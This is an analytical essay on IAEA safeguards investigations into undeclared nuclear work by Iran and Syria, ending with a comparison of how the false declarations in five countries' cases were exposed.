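In August 2002 an exiled opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, announced that Iran was building secret nuclear plants at Natanz and Arak. The following month, the IAEA's Director General asked the president of the Atomic Energy Organization of Iran (AEOI) about them. They agreed that the Director General would visit in October, but Iran did not receive him until February 2003. At Natanz he saw a nearly complete pilot enrichment plant for about 1,000 centrifuges and the construction site of a plant for more than 50,000.

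Iran had started building both plants in 2001 without telling the agency, and arguably it was allowed to. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003), a report to the Board that June, explains that until 26 February 2003 Iran was still under the old version of Code 3.1, which required it to provide design information on a new facility no later than 180 days before nuclear material arrived. The large plant was still years away from receiving any.

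The pilot plant is a closer case. It received its first uranium on 25 June 2003, so the 180-day deadline fell on 27 December 2002, when Iran had still declared nothing. However, the old text said only that states should "normally" meet this deadline, and Iran accepted the modified code during the February visit. The IAEA did not include the late notice of Natanz in its lists of Iran's breaches.

The Kalaye Electric Company, which belonged to the Atomic Energy Organization of Iran, had a workshop in Tehran. Iran said that staff there had made centrifuge parts but had never used nuclear material. If so, Iran had no duty to declare the workshop, because a factory that only makes parts does not count as a nuclear facility under a comprehensive safeguards agreement. But if staff had fed uranium gas into even one centrifuge, Iran should have declared the workshop as an enrichment plant and entered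 the uranium in its accounts.

Iran kept inspectors out in February 2003, let them into part of the site in March and all of it in May, and did not allow environmental sampling until August. By then, staff had moved the equipment to another AEOI company. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Failed to Disclose Its Atomic Steps, Agency Says* reports that inspectors found walls removed and much of the complex repainted. Iran called this normal renovation. The samples still contained particles of enriched uranium that did not match anything in Iran's accounts.

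The agency's enrichment experts also doubted Iran's account of how it had developed its centrifuges. Iran said it had relied on published information, computer simulations and tests without uranium. After seeing Natanz, the experts concluded that nobody could have reached that level by those means alone. On 21 October 2003 Iran admitted it had tested centrifuges with uranium gas at Kalaye in 1999 and 2002. It had also received centrifuge drawings from a clandestine supply network in about 1987.

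No version of Code 3.1 excused the work at Kalaye. Iran should have reported the gas when importing it, its use in the tests, and the enriched and depleted uranium the tests produced.

### False losses in the accounts

The gas came from a shipment of about 1.8 tonnes of uranium compounds that Iran had bought from China in 1991 and never reported. The agency learned of the purchase from China, which confirmed it only after repeated enquiries. Iran replied that the shipment was too small to report, but it had misread the agreement. The threshold it cited applied only to advance notice of imports.

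In March 2003 inspectors examined the cylinders of gas and found one lighter than declared. Iran explained that 1.9 kg had escaped through leaking valves, but staff had actually used that gas in the centrifuges at Kalaye. A second IAEA report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (November 2003), describes several other quantities that Iran had written off as losses and used in secret.

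| Material | Iran's explanation | What Iran later admitted |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 kg of uranium hexafluoride gas | Leaked from cylinders | Staff used it to test centrifuges at Kalaye |
| About 6.9 kg of depleted uranium dioxide | Lost in processing | Staff irradiated it in the Tehran research reactor and extracted plutonium from part of it |
| Natural uranium concentrate, part of 45 kg written off | Lost in processing | Staff made about 12.2 kg of uranium dioxide from it |
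| About 9.4 kg of uranium tetrafluoride | Lost in processing | Staff made 6.5 kg of uranium hexafluoride from it |

A false loss is hard to detect by accounting because real processing also loses material, and these quantities were far too small for a bomb. Once the agency accepts a loss, the missing uranium no longer affects later balances. Chemical analysis exposed one of the lies in July 2003, when laboratories found depleted uranium tetrafluoride in waste from an AEOI laboratory. Iran had said it never made any, but the following month it admitted making the compound from uranium it had reported as lost.

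Analysis also undermined Iran's account of its plutonium. Iran first said it had separated only micrograms, but the IAEA estimated about 100 milligrams, and Iran accepted the higher figure in May 2004. The agency also dated the plutonium, as it had done in North Korea. The preliminary results suggested that Iran could have separated it after 1993, when Iran said the experiments had ended.

By November 2004 the IAEA had taken about 300 environmental samples at sites linked to Iran's centrifuge programme. Some contained uranium particles enriched to about 70 per cent. Iran said that it had never enriched uranium above 1.2 per cent with centrifuges, and it blamed contamination from imported centrifuge parts. The agency's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2004) concluded that the evidence tended "on balance" to support this explanation for much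 of the contamination.

Samples with highly enriched particles contained practically no depleted uranium, which enrichment at the site should also have left behind. This was one reason to believe Iran's claim that the uranium had been enriched abroad. Environmental sampling had exposed Iran's lie about Kalaye, but it also raised suspicions of a more advanced programme that probably did not exist there, because a particle can show that uranium has been in a room without necessarily showing which country enriched it.

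Iran had also hidden a laser enrichment programme. It dismantled the programme's pilot plant in May 2003, three months before letting inspectors visit. In November 2003 the agency said it had so far found no evidence linking the undeclared work to nuclear weapons. The Board formally found Iran in non-compliance in 2005 and referred the case to the UN Security Council in February 2006.

### Fordow

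On 21 September 2009 Iran wrote to the IAEA that it was building another enrichment plant. American, British and French officials briefed the agency about the plant the same week, according to the Arms Control Association's *Secret Iranian Enrichment Facility Revealed*, and their governments announced it publicly on 25 September. The timing suggests that Iran knew the plant was about to be exposed, though it presented its letter as voluntary cooperation.

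Inspectors visited the plant, at Fordow near the city of Qom, on 26 and 27 October. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions of Security Council* (2009), it had room for about 3,000 centrifuges. Workers had installed pipes and mountings but no centrifuges. The layout matched the design information Iran had just supplied and the details several governments had given the agency. The inspectors took environmental samples, but Iran said that no nuclear material had entered the plant, so there was probably little to find. Intelligence exposed Fordow at a stage when accounting and sampling could not have.

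Iran said that Fordow was a backup that would let it continue enrichment if Natanz were bombed, since Israel and the United States had threatened its nuclear plants. It said that the AEOI had acquired the site in the second half of 2007 and planned to open the plant in 2011.

The legal dispute was about Iran's announcement in March 2007, as the Security Council imposed sanctions, that it was suspending modified Code 3.1 and returning to the old 180-day rule. Iran argued that its parliament had never ratified the modified code. Under the old rule, Iran would not have had to declare a plant due to open in 2011 until mid-2010 at the earliest, so its letter declaring the plant would have been early.

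The IAEA replied that the modified code still bound Iran. Under the safeguards agreement, the subsidiary arrangements can change only if both sides agree, so Iran could not withdraw on its own. On this reading, Iran broke the rule even if it decided to build Fordow in late 2007, because it waited about two years to report the plant.

The dates Iran gave also mattered to its defence. If it had decided to build the plant before March 2007, it would have broken the modified code while it still accepted that code. Satellite images showed construction at the site between 2002 and 2004 and again from 2006, and some governments alleged that design work began in 2006. But the images could not show what the construction was intended for. Iran said the site was one of several shelters it had prepared for various organisations, and that it had later assigned this one to the AEOI. The agency asked to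 see the original drawings and interview the designers. On 27 November 2009 the Board urged Iran to clarify the plant's purpose and history, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Rebukes Iran Over Secret Facility*.

### What inspectors saw at Natanz meanwhile

While Iran was building Fordow, inspectors were closely monitoring its main enrichment plant at Natanz. They made 31 unannounced inspections there between March 2007 and November 2009, and cameras and seals covered the uranium and the centrifuges. Environmental samples showed that Iran had kept to its declared limit of 5 per cent enrichment, and the agency reported that it continued to verify that Iran had not diverted its declared material.

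Those findings were probably correct, but they revealed little about Fordow. Iran later told inspectors that some of the equipment at Fordow had come from Natanz, and that Natanz would help with jobs such as assembling centrifuges. Nuclear accounts do not cover pipes and electrical cabinets, so Iran could supply the secret plant from the declared one without creating a discrepancy in its uranium balance. The Additional Protocol would have given inspectors more information about centrifuge production, but Iran had stopped applying it in February 2006.

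A large declared programme can make a hidden one easier to build. It trains the engineers and gives the government an innocent reason to buy equipment. An analyst who learns that Iran has bought centrifuge parts cannot assume they are for a secret plant, whereas the same purchase by a country with no enrichment programme would be alarming.

Inspections at declared plants still limited what Iran could do with Fordow. A hidden enrichment plant needs uranium gas, which Iran would have had to take from its declared stock or obtain from a secret supply. Inspectors were likely to notice the first, and the second would have given foreign intelligence services more to find. Close inspection of the declared programme made cheating harder and more expensive, but it could not establish that Iran had declared every plant. After Fordow, the IAEA said it was less confident that no other undeclared plants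 existed.

### Uranium traces at older sites

The third dispute concerned work that Iran had finished years before. The dispute began at Lavisan-Shian, a Ministry of Defence site in Tehran where Iran demolished all the buildings after November 2003. Iran said that it was returning the land to the city, and that the site's research centre had worked on defence against nuclear attack and had handled no nuclear material that it had to declare. Inspectors took soil and plant samples in June 2004 and found no trace of nuclear material, but the agency warned at the time that the site had been cleared so thoroughly that a trace would be very hard to detect.

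In 2018, Israeli agents took a large archive of nuclear documents from a warehouse in Tehran. That September, Israel's prime minister publicly named a second warehouse, at Turquzabad, as a secret nuclear store. Iran was then applying the Additional Protocol under its 2015 nuclear deal with six world powers. Inspectors used the protocol to visit Turquzabad in 2019 and two other undeclared sites, Varamin and Marivan, in 2020. They found man-made uranium particles at all three (IAEA, 2025).

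The Board later asked for a full assessment, which the IAEA delivered on 31 May 2025 as *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran (GOV/2025/25)*. According to Malaya's *Damning IAEA report spells out past secret nuclear activities in Iran*, the agency concluded that Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Marivan had belonged to an undeclared, structured nuclear programme that Iran ran until the early 2000s. It also found that Iranian scientists at Lavisan-Shian had used a disc of uranium metal at least twice in 2003 to make explosively driven neutron sources, which can start the chain reaction in a bomb. The clean soil samples of 2004 had therefore been poor evidence that no nuclear work had been done there.

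Iran stored nuclear material or heavily contaminated equipment from the programme at Turquzabad between 2009 and 2018, and the agency does not know where it went. The operators of Varamin had sorted containers into five "essential" ones and eight non-essential ones, according to The Jerusalem Post, which cites Albright. One of the essential containers held small cylinders for uranium gas.

Further evidence came from ordinary accounting, which showed that uranium was missing from the Jabr Ibn Hayan laboratories in Tehran, where Iran had kept unreported uranium imports from China and turned some of them into metal. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report* (2025) notes that the IAEA first revealed in May 2025 that it considered the missing material and the four sites directly connected. The shortfall at this declared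 laboratory had become more meaningful once inspectors knew about the undeclared sites.

Iran denied leaving anything undeclared. In its official reply, it said that its security services had found further signs that sabotage or a "malicious act" had contaminated the places inspectors visited. Particles alone cannot rule this out, since a saboteur could plant a few, and Israel had shown that its agents could operate in Tehran. But planted particles would not explain the uranium missing from the laboratory, and the IAEA found Iran's answers not technically credible.

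The IAEA concluded that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and activities at Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad. It did not include Marivan in that finding, although it judged the site to be part of the wider programme. Lavisan-Shian had belonged to the Ministry of Defence, not the Atomic Energy Organization of Iran (AEOI), so an honest accountant at the AEOI might not have known what was there. A government can keep material out of its accounts either by ordering the accounting office to lie or by not telling the office about the material.

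### The finding of June 2025 and the attacks

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board of Governors found Iran in non-compliance because of its "many failures" since 2019 to cooperate over undeclared material and activities. It also found that the agency could not verify that Iran had not diverted nuclear material. The decision did not refer Iran to the Security Council, which diplomats said would take a second resolution, according to Iran International's *Iran announces nuclear countermeasures after IAEA non-compliance resolution*.

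The same day, Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran had again stopped applying modified Code 3.1 in February 2021, so it had given no notice when it decided to build the plant. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that morning. The United States attacked three nuclear facilities on 22 June. The attacks destroyed or badly damaged Iran's other enrichment plants, and by the end of the month the IAEA had decided to withdraw all its inspectors.

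The agency's inspectors have never seen the Isfahan plant. Iran has said only that it was "subjected to" military attack, and diplomats think it is in a network of tunnels that was one of the targets, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The agency lists the plant among Iran's 22 declared nuclear facilities but does not know whether it contains nuclear material. The declaration is of little use for verification because inspectors do not know exactly where the plant is.

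The agency also lost track of Iran's most sensitive uranium. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026), a report from June 2026, estimates that when the attacks began Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent. If all of it was at 60 per cent, it contained

440.9 kg × 0.60 ≈ 265 kg of uranium-235

or between ten and eleven significant quantities. Iran would probably enrich it further before using it in a weapon, but most of the work of enrichment is already done at that level. No other non-nuclear-weapon state in the NPT has produced uranium enriched to 60 per cent.

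Iran points out that the treaty does not prohibit enrichment to 60 per cent and that the agency was monitoring the stock. Both statements were correct until the attacks. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of the 440.9 kg, and the agency estimated the other 8 kg from operating records. Iran's account of this uranium was therefore among the best-tested parts of its programme. That account was out of date within days, because the agency could no longer check whether the material was buried, damaged or somewhere else.

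Some of the uranium had been in the tunnels at Isfahan. In February 2026 the agency reported that satellite images showed vehicles regularly moving around the entrance. The agency could not tell from the images what the vehicles carried, so it asked to go in and measure the material, but Iran did not agree.

In February 2021, more than four years before the attacks, the agency lost access to the workshops where Iran made and assembled centrifuges. It therefore cannot say how many centrifuges Iran has, or whether Iran has enough to equip a secret plant, and bombing the known enrichment halls did not change that.

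### Access in late 2026

On 2 July 2025 Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. Two months later, Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo on procedures for resuming inspections, and inspectors visited some sites that had not been attacked. Iran ended the Cairo agreement on 20 November, the day the Board passed another resolution demanding information about the uranium. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked again, and the agency stopped its inspections. It returned to the Bushehr nuclear power station in early June.

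By November the gap in the agency's knowledge had lasted almost 18 months. In a confidential report on 13 November, it said it was "increasingly concerned" about the Isfahan plant, according to Reuters. It also urged Iran to take "incremental steps" towards letting inspectors back in, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Six days later, at a Board meeting, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling", according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed* (2026). Inspectors had visited only Bushehr in the previous quarter, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026).

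Iran argues that its safeguards agreement does not cover wartime. Mohammad Eslami, the head of the Atomic Energy Organization of Iran (AEOI), told Nuclear Engineering International that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) could not claim a right to inspect bombed sites until there were approved rules for doing so. Iran also cites security, which is a serious concern because if it tells inspectors where its uranium is and the information leaks, its enemies could bomb the site.

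The IAEA responds that the agreement remains in force and that Iran cannot suspend it under any circumstances. Rafael Grossi, its Director General, told the Security Council in October that Iran was legally obliged to grant access, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). The agreement also requires Iran to report without delay on nuclear material affected by an unusual event such as an attack, but Iran had not filed that report by June 2026.

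Iran's argument about bombed sites does not explain all its refusals. The agency counted 13 declared facilities that the June 2025 attacks had not affected, three of them at Bushehr. In the months before its June 2026 report, the agency received no information about the other ten, which include the Tehran research reactor and the Jabr Ibn Hayan laboratories, and could not inspect them.

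## Syria's al-Kibar reactor: verification when a state declares nothing

Iran had declared its main enrichment plants, so inspectors could compare its accounts with what they measured there. Syria gave the IAEA no account of its most important nuclear project, a reactor at al-Kibar, near Dair Alzour in eastern Syria. Syria had a comprehensive safeguards agreement, and inspectors visited its small research reactor in Damascus, but they had no reason to go to al-Kibar.

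### The air strike and the late warning

Syria built the reactor between about 2001 and 2007. It resembled North Korea's 25-megawatt reactor at Yongbyon, and American intelligence concluded that North Korea had helped Syria build it. Much of the building was below ground, and extra sections of wall and roof disguised its shape.

Foreign intelligence services took years to work out what the building at al-Kibar was. Al Majalla's *Inside Assad's nuclear secrets* (2026) quotes Amos Yadlin, then head of Israeli military intelligence, who put Israel's knowledge of Syrian nuclear work in 2006 at "5 or 6 out of 100". Israel obtained photographs of the inside of the building in March 2007. The magazine repeats the journalist David Makovsky's account that Israeli agents copied them from a computer at the Vienna home of Ibrahim Othman, head of Syria's Atomic Energy Commission, while he was at an IAEA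 Board meeting. If so, Othman, whose commission dealt with the IAEA on Syria's behalf, had pictures of the undeclared reactor.

Israel showed its evidence to the United States. President George W. Bush favoured exposing the reactor and applying diplomatic pressure, but Israel's prime minister thought that would not be enough. Neither government told the IAEA. Israel bombed the building on 6 September 2007 and did not admit it until 2018.

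Syria salvaged some of the equipment, then demolished and buried what was left within seven weeks. The dated reports listed in the Institute for Science and International Security's *Syria* show how little time outsiders had. The institute published satellite images of the suspected site on 24 October, reported the next day that Syria had dismantled it, and found new construction there by January.

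The United States gave the IAEA its information in April 2008, more than seven months after the strike. The Director General regretted both this delay and the use of force before the agency could establish the facts, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011). If the IAEA had received the information in the summer of 2007, Syria might well have refused inspectors entry, but the building would still have been standing, and Syria could not have blamed Israeli bombs for any uranium inspectors found.

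### No entry to compare with a measurement

Syria had recorded no opening stock, receipts, shipments or closing stock for al-Kibar. Material unaccounted for (MUF) is calculated from those four figures, so it was zero and would have stayed zero however much fuel Syria made.

According to the allegation the IAEA received, the reactor had not yet started and contained no nuclear material. Syria's clearest breach was therefore its failure to give the agency the required design information about a new reactor. Syria could hardly have argued, as Iran could about Natanz, that this information was not yet due. Israeli intelligence estimated in 2007 that the reactor was about two months from operating, so the deadline had passed even under the old version of Code 3.1.

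Inspections did succeed at the research reactor in Damascus. Environmental samples from 2008 and 2009 contained uranium particles of a type Syria had not declared. Further sampling did not support Syria's first two explanations. Syria then admitted that staff had made tens of grams of a uranium compound from yellowcake produced at a phosphate plant in Homs. It corrected its accounts and let inspectors visit Homs in April 2011, and the agency returned the matter to routine safeguards.

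Inspectors had spent almost three years pursuing tens of grams of material that Syria had not declared. In 2026, in a place they had never visited, they found about 73 tonnes of undeclared uranium from the al-Kibar project, around a million times as much.

### What the agency pieced together

Inspectors visited al-Kibar only once, in June 2008, before Syria stopped cooperating. By then they could see no reactor, but the pumps and some of the pipes were still there. The samples they took contained chemically processed natural uranium, graphite and stainless steel.

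The graphite particles were too small for laboratories to test whether the graphite was pure enough for a reactor, and the steel had other possible uses. The uranium was harder to explain, because a military building with no nuclear purpose should not have had processed uranium around it. But the agency could not determine where the uranium came from.

The International Atomic Energy Agency compared commercial satellite pictures from before the strike with known reactors, and found that the building's dimensions matched those of the one at Yongbyon. Two governments supplied images of the ruins, which showed a large central hall, a cylindrical radiation shield and a pond for used fuel. The agency bought a radar image to check them, and it matched as far as its resolution allowed.

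The water supply was probably the best evidence, since the agency could study much of it without relying on another government's pictures. A reactor produces a lot of heat. Before the strike, pipes carried river water to the building and returned it downstream, and the pumps could move enough to cool a 25-megawatt reactor. After the strike, Syria removed parts of the return pipe and connected the pumps to a water treatment plant about 5 km away. It then told the agency that the pumps had been meant to supply this plant.

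The agency also studied Syria's purchases of pumps, graphite and barite, a heavy mineral that helps concrete block radiation. Some records of these purchases came from outside Syria, so the agency could use them to check Syria's account.

| Evidence | Syria's explanation | The IAEA's reasons for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The building | A military site connected with missiles | Its layout and openings did not suit missile work, which would not have needed so much river water |
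| The pumps | They supplied the water treatment plant | No pipe linked them to the plant until after the strike |
| Electricity | The area had too little for a reactor | The site had buried high-voltage equipment, and inspectors saw all the pumps running |
| Uranium particles | They came from Israeli missiles | Their shape and distribution made this unlikely |
| Barite | It was for radiotherapy rooms in hospitals | Shipping papers gave its use as acid filtration, and Syria cancelled the remaining deliveries after the strike |

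Some of these replies are stronger than others. The barite evidence is suspicious because hospitals would have needed the material just as much after the strike, but the agency concluded only that it could not exclude a nuclear use. Information about Israel's munitions might have settled the question of the missiles, but Israel gave the agency none. Syria could have strengthened its case by providing building plans or by showing inspectors the rubble and the remains of the bombs. It refused, arguing that it had no obligation to give the agency anything further about a military site. The agency replied that safeguards agreements contain no exemption for military sites and offered ways to protect military secrets.

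### A finding without a confession

On 24 May 2011 the Director General, Yukiya Amano, reported that the building was "very likely" a nuclear reactor that Syria should have declared. He acknowledged that absolute proof is not possible in safeguards and that the agency has to draw reasonable inferences. He did not assess three other places in Syria that governments had linked to the reactor, because inspectors had never been allowed to see them.

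The Board found Syria in non-compliance on 9 June and reported it to the UN Security Council. Hibbs (2011) reports in *The IAEA and Syria* that the vote was nearly three to one, with Russia and China voting against and many states abstaining. Russian and Chinese opposition also meant the Security Council would not act.

Several developing countries objected that "very likely" was too weak a basis for such a finding. According to Hibbs, the agency had told them in May that its experts were virtually certain and that cautious lawyers had added the qualification. He thought the deeper problem was that many of these countries no longer trusted the agency's technical judgment. They had some reason for distrust, since the agency was confirming a conclusion the United States had announced first and relied partly on images from governments. But this does not explain the water pipes or the uranium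 particles, and Syria had for three years withheld evidence that might have refuted the accusation.

In September 2014, long after the vote, Russia tried to remove Syria from the Board's agenda, with China's support. The Moscow Times' *Russia Fails to Remove Syrian Nuclear Probe From UN Agenda* (2014) reports that the attempt failed, although only 17 of the 35 members voted against it.

### Why the agency never requested a special inspection

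The agency had been asking since 2008 to visit the three related sites, and Syria had kept refusing. Special inspections exist for just this situation. Starting in 2009, the United States urged Amano to request one, but he never did.

In *The IAEA Should Call for a Special Inspection in Syria* (2009), Acton, Fitzpatrick and the agency's former head of safeguards, Goldschmidt, argued early on that Syria could stall the investigation indefinitely by refusing voluntary visits, whereas refusing a special inspection would give the Board grounds to find it non-compliant. They warned that if the agency did not use its strongest power in so clear a case, other states would cite Syria as a precedent. They also criticised the then Director General for saying that countries are "innocent until proven guilty", because a suspect in a criminal case cannot halt the police investigation.

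Advocates of a special inspection in Syria overstated the legal effect of requesting one. They claimed that a request would have made the agency's demands for access binding, which Arms Control Law's *An IAEA Special Inspection of Parchin?* (2013) disputes. Inspectors would still have needed Syria's consent, and if Syria had refused, the agency would have had to turn to a divided Board.

*Syria and the IAEA* (Hibbs, 2011) explains Amano's reluctance to seek a special inspection. Syria appeared to have been removing evidence, and if inspectors found nothing, it would claim vindication and the agency would lose credibility. Western governments were trying to draw Syria into peace talks with Israel, and some Board members feared that a second confrontation would take pressure off Iran. Others were angry that Israel had bombed the site and that the United States had withheld its information for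 so long. The agency's experience was also discouraging, because although Romania had invited a special inspection in 1992, North Korea had refused one in 1993 and announced that it would leave the NPT.

Later evidence weakens the argument that inspectors might have found nothing. When they took samples at the three places in 2024, 16 years after first asking, they found processed uranium at one of them. An earlier visit would probably have found it too, unless the contamination came later. Amano could not have known this, and Syria would probably have refused anyway. But the Board could then have voted on the plain fact of the refusal, without first having to accept the agency's reconstruction of a demolished building.

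That might have won over some of the states that abstained. It is less likely to have changed Russia's vote, which Hibbs attributes to its ties with Syria and its anger over NATO's intervention in Libya. A request would therefore have done more to preserve the agency's power for later cases than to get inspectors into the sites in Syria.

### What changed after Assad

The first progress came under President Bashar al-Assad, who let inspectors take the 2024 samples, according to Space War. He was overthrown that December, before the agency had reported the results. In September 2025 the Director General, Rafael Grossi, told the Board that some of the particles were consistent with turning uranium ore concentrate into uranium oxide, an early step in making reactor fuel (quoted in Arms Control Today, 2025). The new Syrian authorities said they had no information that could explain the particles.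 They had already let inspectors return in June to collect more samples and had promised unrestricted access.

On 17 July 2026 Syria told the agency about an undeclared site that might hold nuclear material. According to Nuclear Engineering International, Syria said it had acted "on its own initiative". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) gives a different account, in which Israeli and American officials said they had been discussing a store known as Site 99 for more than a year. They also said Israel had bombed its entrances soon after Assad fell. When the United States raised the matter, Syrian officials said they had not known the site held nuclear material.

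The accounts are compatible, because Syria could have chosen to report a store it first heard about from the Americans. If Axios is right, the change of government was not enough to produce a complete declaration. The new government wanted good relations with the agency, but it had not inherited an accurate record of what its predecessor had hidden, and foreign intelligence again had to supply the missing information.

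Intelligence was more accurate about where the material was than about what it was. An American official had described yellowcake and "leftovers" from al-Kibar. The journalist Liechtenstein (2026) reports in *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says* that, according to Grossi, inspectors in August had to tear down walls and squeeze through narrow passages to reach the material. They found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, 55 tonnes of it in finished fuel rods.

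The rods are slightly more than a full load for a reactor like the one at Yongbyon. Based on Albright's estimate for North Korea's early fuel, a full load would have yielded about 14 kg of plutonium, or almost two significant quantities, before losses in extraction. Syria never ran the al-Kibar reactor, so the fuel contains no plutonium produced there.

Excavation at al-Kibar uncovered cooling equipment that the agency judged consistent with a reactor. According to Murphy's *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran* (2026), Grossi's report of 1 September 2026 established that the Assad government had failed to declare the reactor, a plant that made its fuel, and a fuel store. The report also described the purposes of the three related sites, which the agency had been unable to assess in 2011. One was for processing uranium or making fuel, and the other two had stored construction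 materials. Syria had also planned reprocessing at one of the storage sites, according to the Associated Press' *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026).

The fuel and the excavated equipment confirmed the 2011 assessment far more directly than the satellite images could. In *Syrian nuclear reactor could have been useful for weapons, IAEA chief says*, Murphy (2026) reports that Grossi called the reactor "very efficient" at producing material for weapons but declined to say what Assad had intended, because intentions "cannot be judged". Weapons are the most plausible purpose, since the reactor was not designed to generate electricity and there were plans to extract plutonium, although inspectors have reported no work on a bomb.

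Syria has now filed the missing accounting reports and design information, almost 19 years after the strike. On 9 September the Board agreed by consensus that Syria was no longer non-compliant, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board resolves issues over past Syrian nuclear activities*. The European Union and Britain urged Syria to adopt the Additional Protocol.

The investigation has left gaps. Zappei and Colborne (2026), in *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete*, report that nobody had asked Grossi to investigate North Korea's role further. In *Syria*, Britain's representative, Farrey (2026), said the Board still needed to learn where the uranium came from. The uranium's origin matters for the accounts because inspectors can count the 73 tonnes and check in future that none of it leaves, but they cannot tell whether any is already missing until they know how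 much uranium Syria started with.

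## What exposed the false accounts, and what the five cases cannot show

The five countries differ most in what exposed them. Iran has three rows in the table because outsiders uncovered its hidden work three separate times. South Africa is included for comparison because inspectors found no sign that it had cheated in its 1991 inventory. The times are approximate. They run from the start of the secret work to the first solid outside evidence of it or, for South Africa, to the government's announcement.

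| Case | Type of cheating | First source of exposure | Role of the national accounts | Time to discovery | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | Missing entries for uranium and enrichment plants | A defector and American satellite photographs, after the 1991 war | Correct on reactor fuel, irrelevant to the rest | 10 years (1981–1991) | Inspectors dismantled the programme under the ceasefire |
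| North Korea | False entry for plutonium | IAEA samples from a declared plant | Gave a history that the samples contradicted | 3 years (1989–1992) | It left the NPT and built weapons |
| South Africa | None found | The president's announcement, after outside suspicion | Contained errors, but operating records supported the total | 15 years (1978–1993) | The IAEA accepted the inventory |
| Iran: imports and centrifuge tests | Missing entries and false losses | An opposition group's announcement about Natanz | Invented losses hid the material | 12 years (1991–2003) | Non-compliance finding, but enrichment continued |
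| Iran: Fordow | Late declaration | Western intelligence | None, as the plant held no nuclear material | 2 years by Iran's dates (2007–2009) | Iran kept the plant until the 2025 attacks |
| Iran: older sites | No declaration | Mainly Israeli intelligence | A shortfall at a declared laboratory later supported the case | 15 years or more (to 2018) | Second non-compliance finding, material still missing |
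| Syria | No declaration | Israeli intelligence | None for the reactor | 6 years (2001–2007) | Israel bombed the reactor, and a later government declared it |

### False entries and missing entries

Accounting should detect false entries but not missing ones, and the cases in the table broadly fit this pattern. Laboratories contradicted North Korea's figures within about two months of its initial report, while Iraq's enrichment programme ran for ten years on uranium that never entered the accounts.

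Iran's false claims of lost material are an exception, because inspectors cannot weigh material that is supposedly gone, and there is no customer to ask about it. North Korea's accounts also balanced until laboratories analysed its samples. In both countries, the accounts were useful only because inspectors could compare them with physical evidence.

Some missing entries are exceptions as well. China confirmed a uranium sale that Iran had never reported, and swipe samples from Syria's declared research reactor picked up uranium from undeclared experiments. *Proliferation Alert!* (Findlay, 2015) examines the eight countries whose safeguards breaches had led to special reports to the IAEA's Board or the Security Council. One was Egypt, where IAEA staff noticed that scientific publications described materials and activities missing from the country's declarations. A state can safely leave something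 out only if the hidden work has no contact with declared sites, foreign suppliers or published research.

### Who finds the hidden sites

In all five countries, the discovery of major undeclared sites began outside the inspectorate. In North Korea, inspectors detected the undeclared plutonium work themselves, but American satellites found the waste stores. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, counts four countries where the IAEA investigated what proved to be undeclared facilities. Tips from intelligence agencies mainly or wholly prompted the investigations in Syria, North Korea and Iran, and in Iraq the inspectors had special powers from the Security Council. Baker adds that, according to some analysts, American intelligence had already told the agency what the Iranian opposition group reported in 2002.

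The exceptions are smaller cases on Findlay's list. Egypt is the clearest one, because the IAEA's own staff started the inquiry. In 1992 Romania's new government asked for an inspection after discovering that the previous regime had secretly separated about 100 milligrams of plutonium. South Korea reported in 2004 that its scientists had enriched about 200 milligrams of uranium four years earlier.

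South Korea had refused IAEA requests to visit its laser centre in 2002 and 2003. It disclosed the experiments while preparing its first declaration under the Additional Protocol, so having to declare more may have led it to reveal what inspectors had been unable to see. It also said the scientists had acted without the government's knowledge. If so, its national accounting system had failed to detect cheating by people inside the country, the task such systems are best suited to.

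A hidden store is harder to find than a hidden plant because it needs few people and involves little observable activity. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, consider a leak from someone with inside knowledge the surest way to find one.

### What a false declaration is worth

North Korea provides the best evidence that even a false declaration helps inspectors. It had declared only one processing campaign, but samples showed that the plant had operated in several different years. The contradiction showed that the government's history was wrong and gave the agency grounds to demand more access, which the samples alone would not have done.

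Syria had declared nothing about its reactor, but once accused, it had to explain the pumps, the barite and the uranium particles, and the IAEA could test those explanations. Answers given under questioning are less useful than an advance declaration because the state may already know some of the evidence and can tailor its story to fit.

A declaration helps little if inspectors can't test it, as with Iran's Isfahan enrichment plant, which they have never seen. Old events are also hard to check. In 2008 the IAEA called Libya's account of how it had acquired centrifuge technology "not inconsistent" with the agency's findings. Findlay says the agency used this phrase when it had too little information to confirm a statement but no credible information against it.

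A true declaration can also mislead if it covers only part of a programme, as Iraq's correct account of its reactor fuel did.

### Cheats that nobody found

A detection rate is the number of cheats found divided by the number of cheats there were, and nobody knows the second number. Baker cites a count of seven non-nuclear-weapon states that pursued nuclear weapons while in the NPT: Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, South Korea, Syria and Yugoslavia. If *u* others did so without anyone finding out, then

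share discovered = 7 / (7 + u)

The share is 100 per cent if *u* is zero, 88 per cent if it is one and 50 per cent if it is seven. The public record would look the same for all three values.

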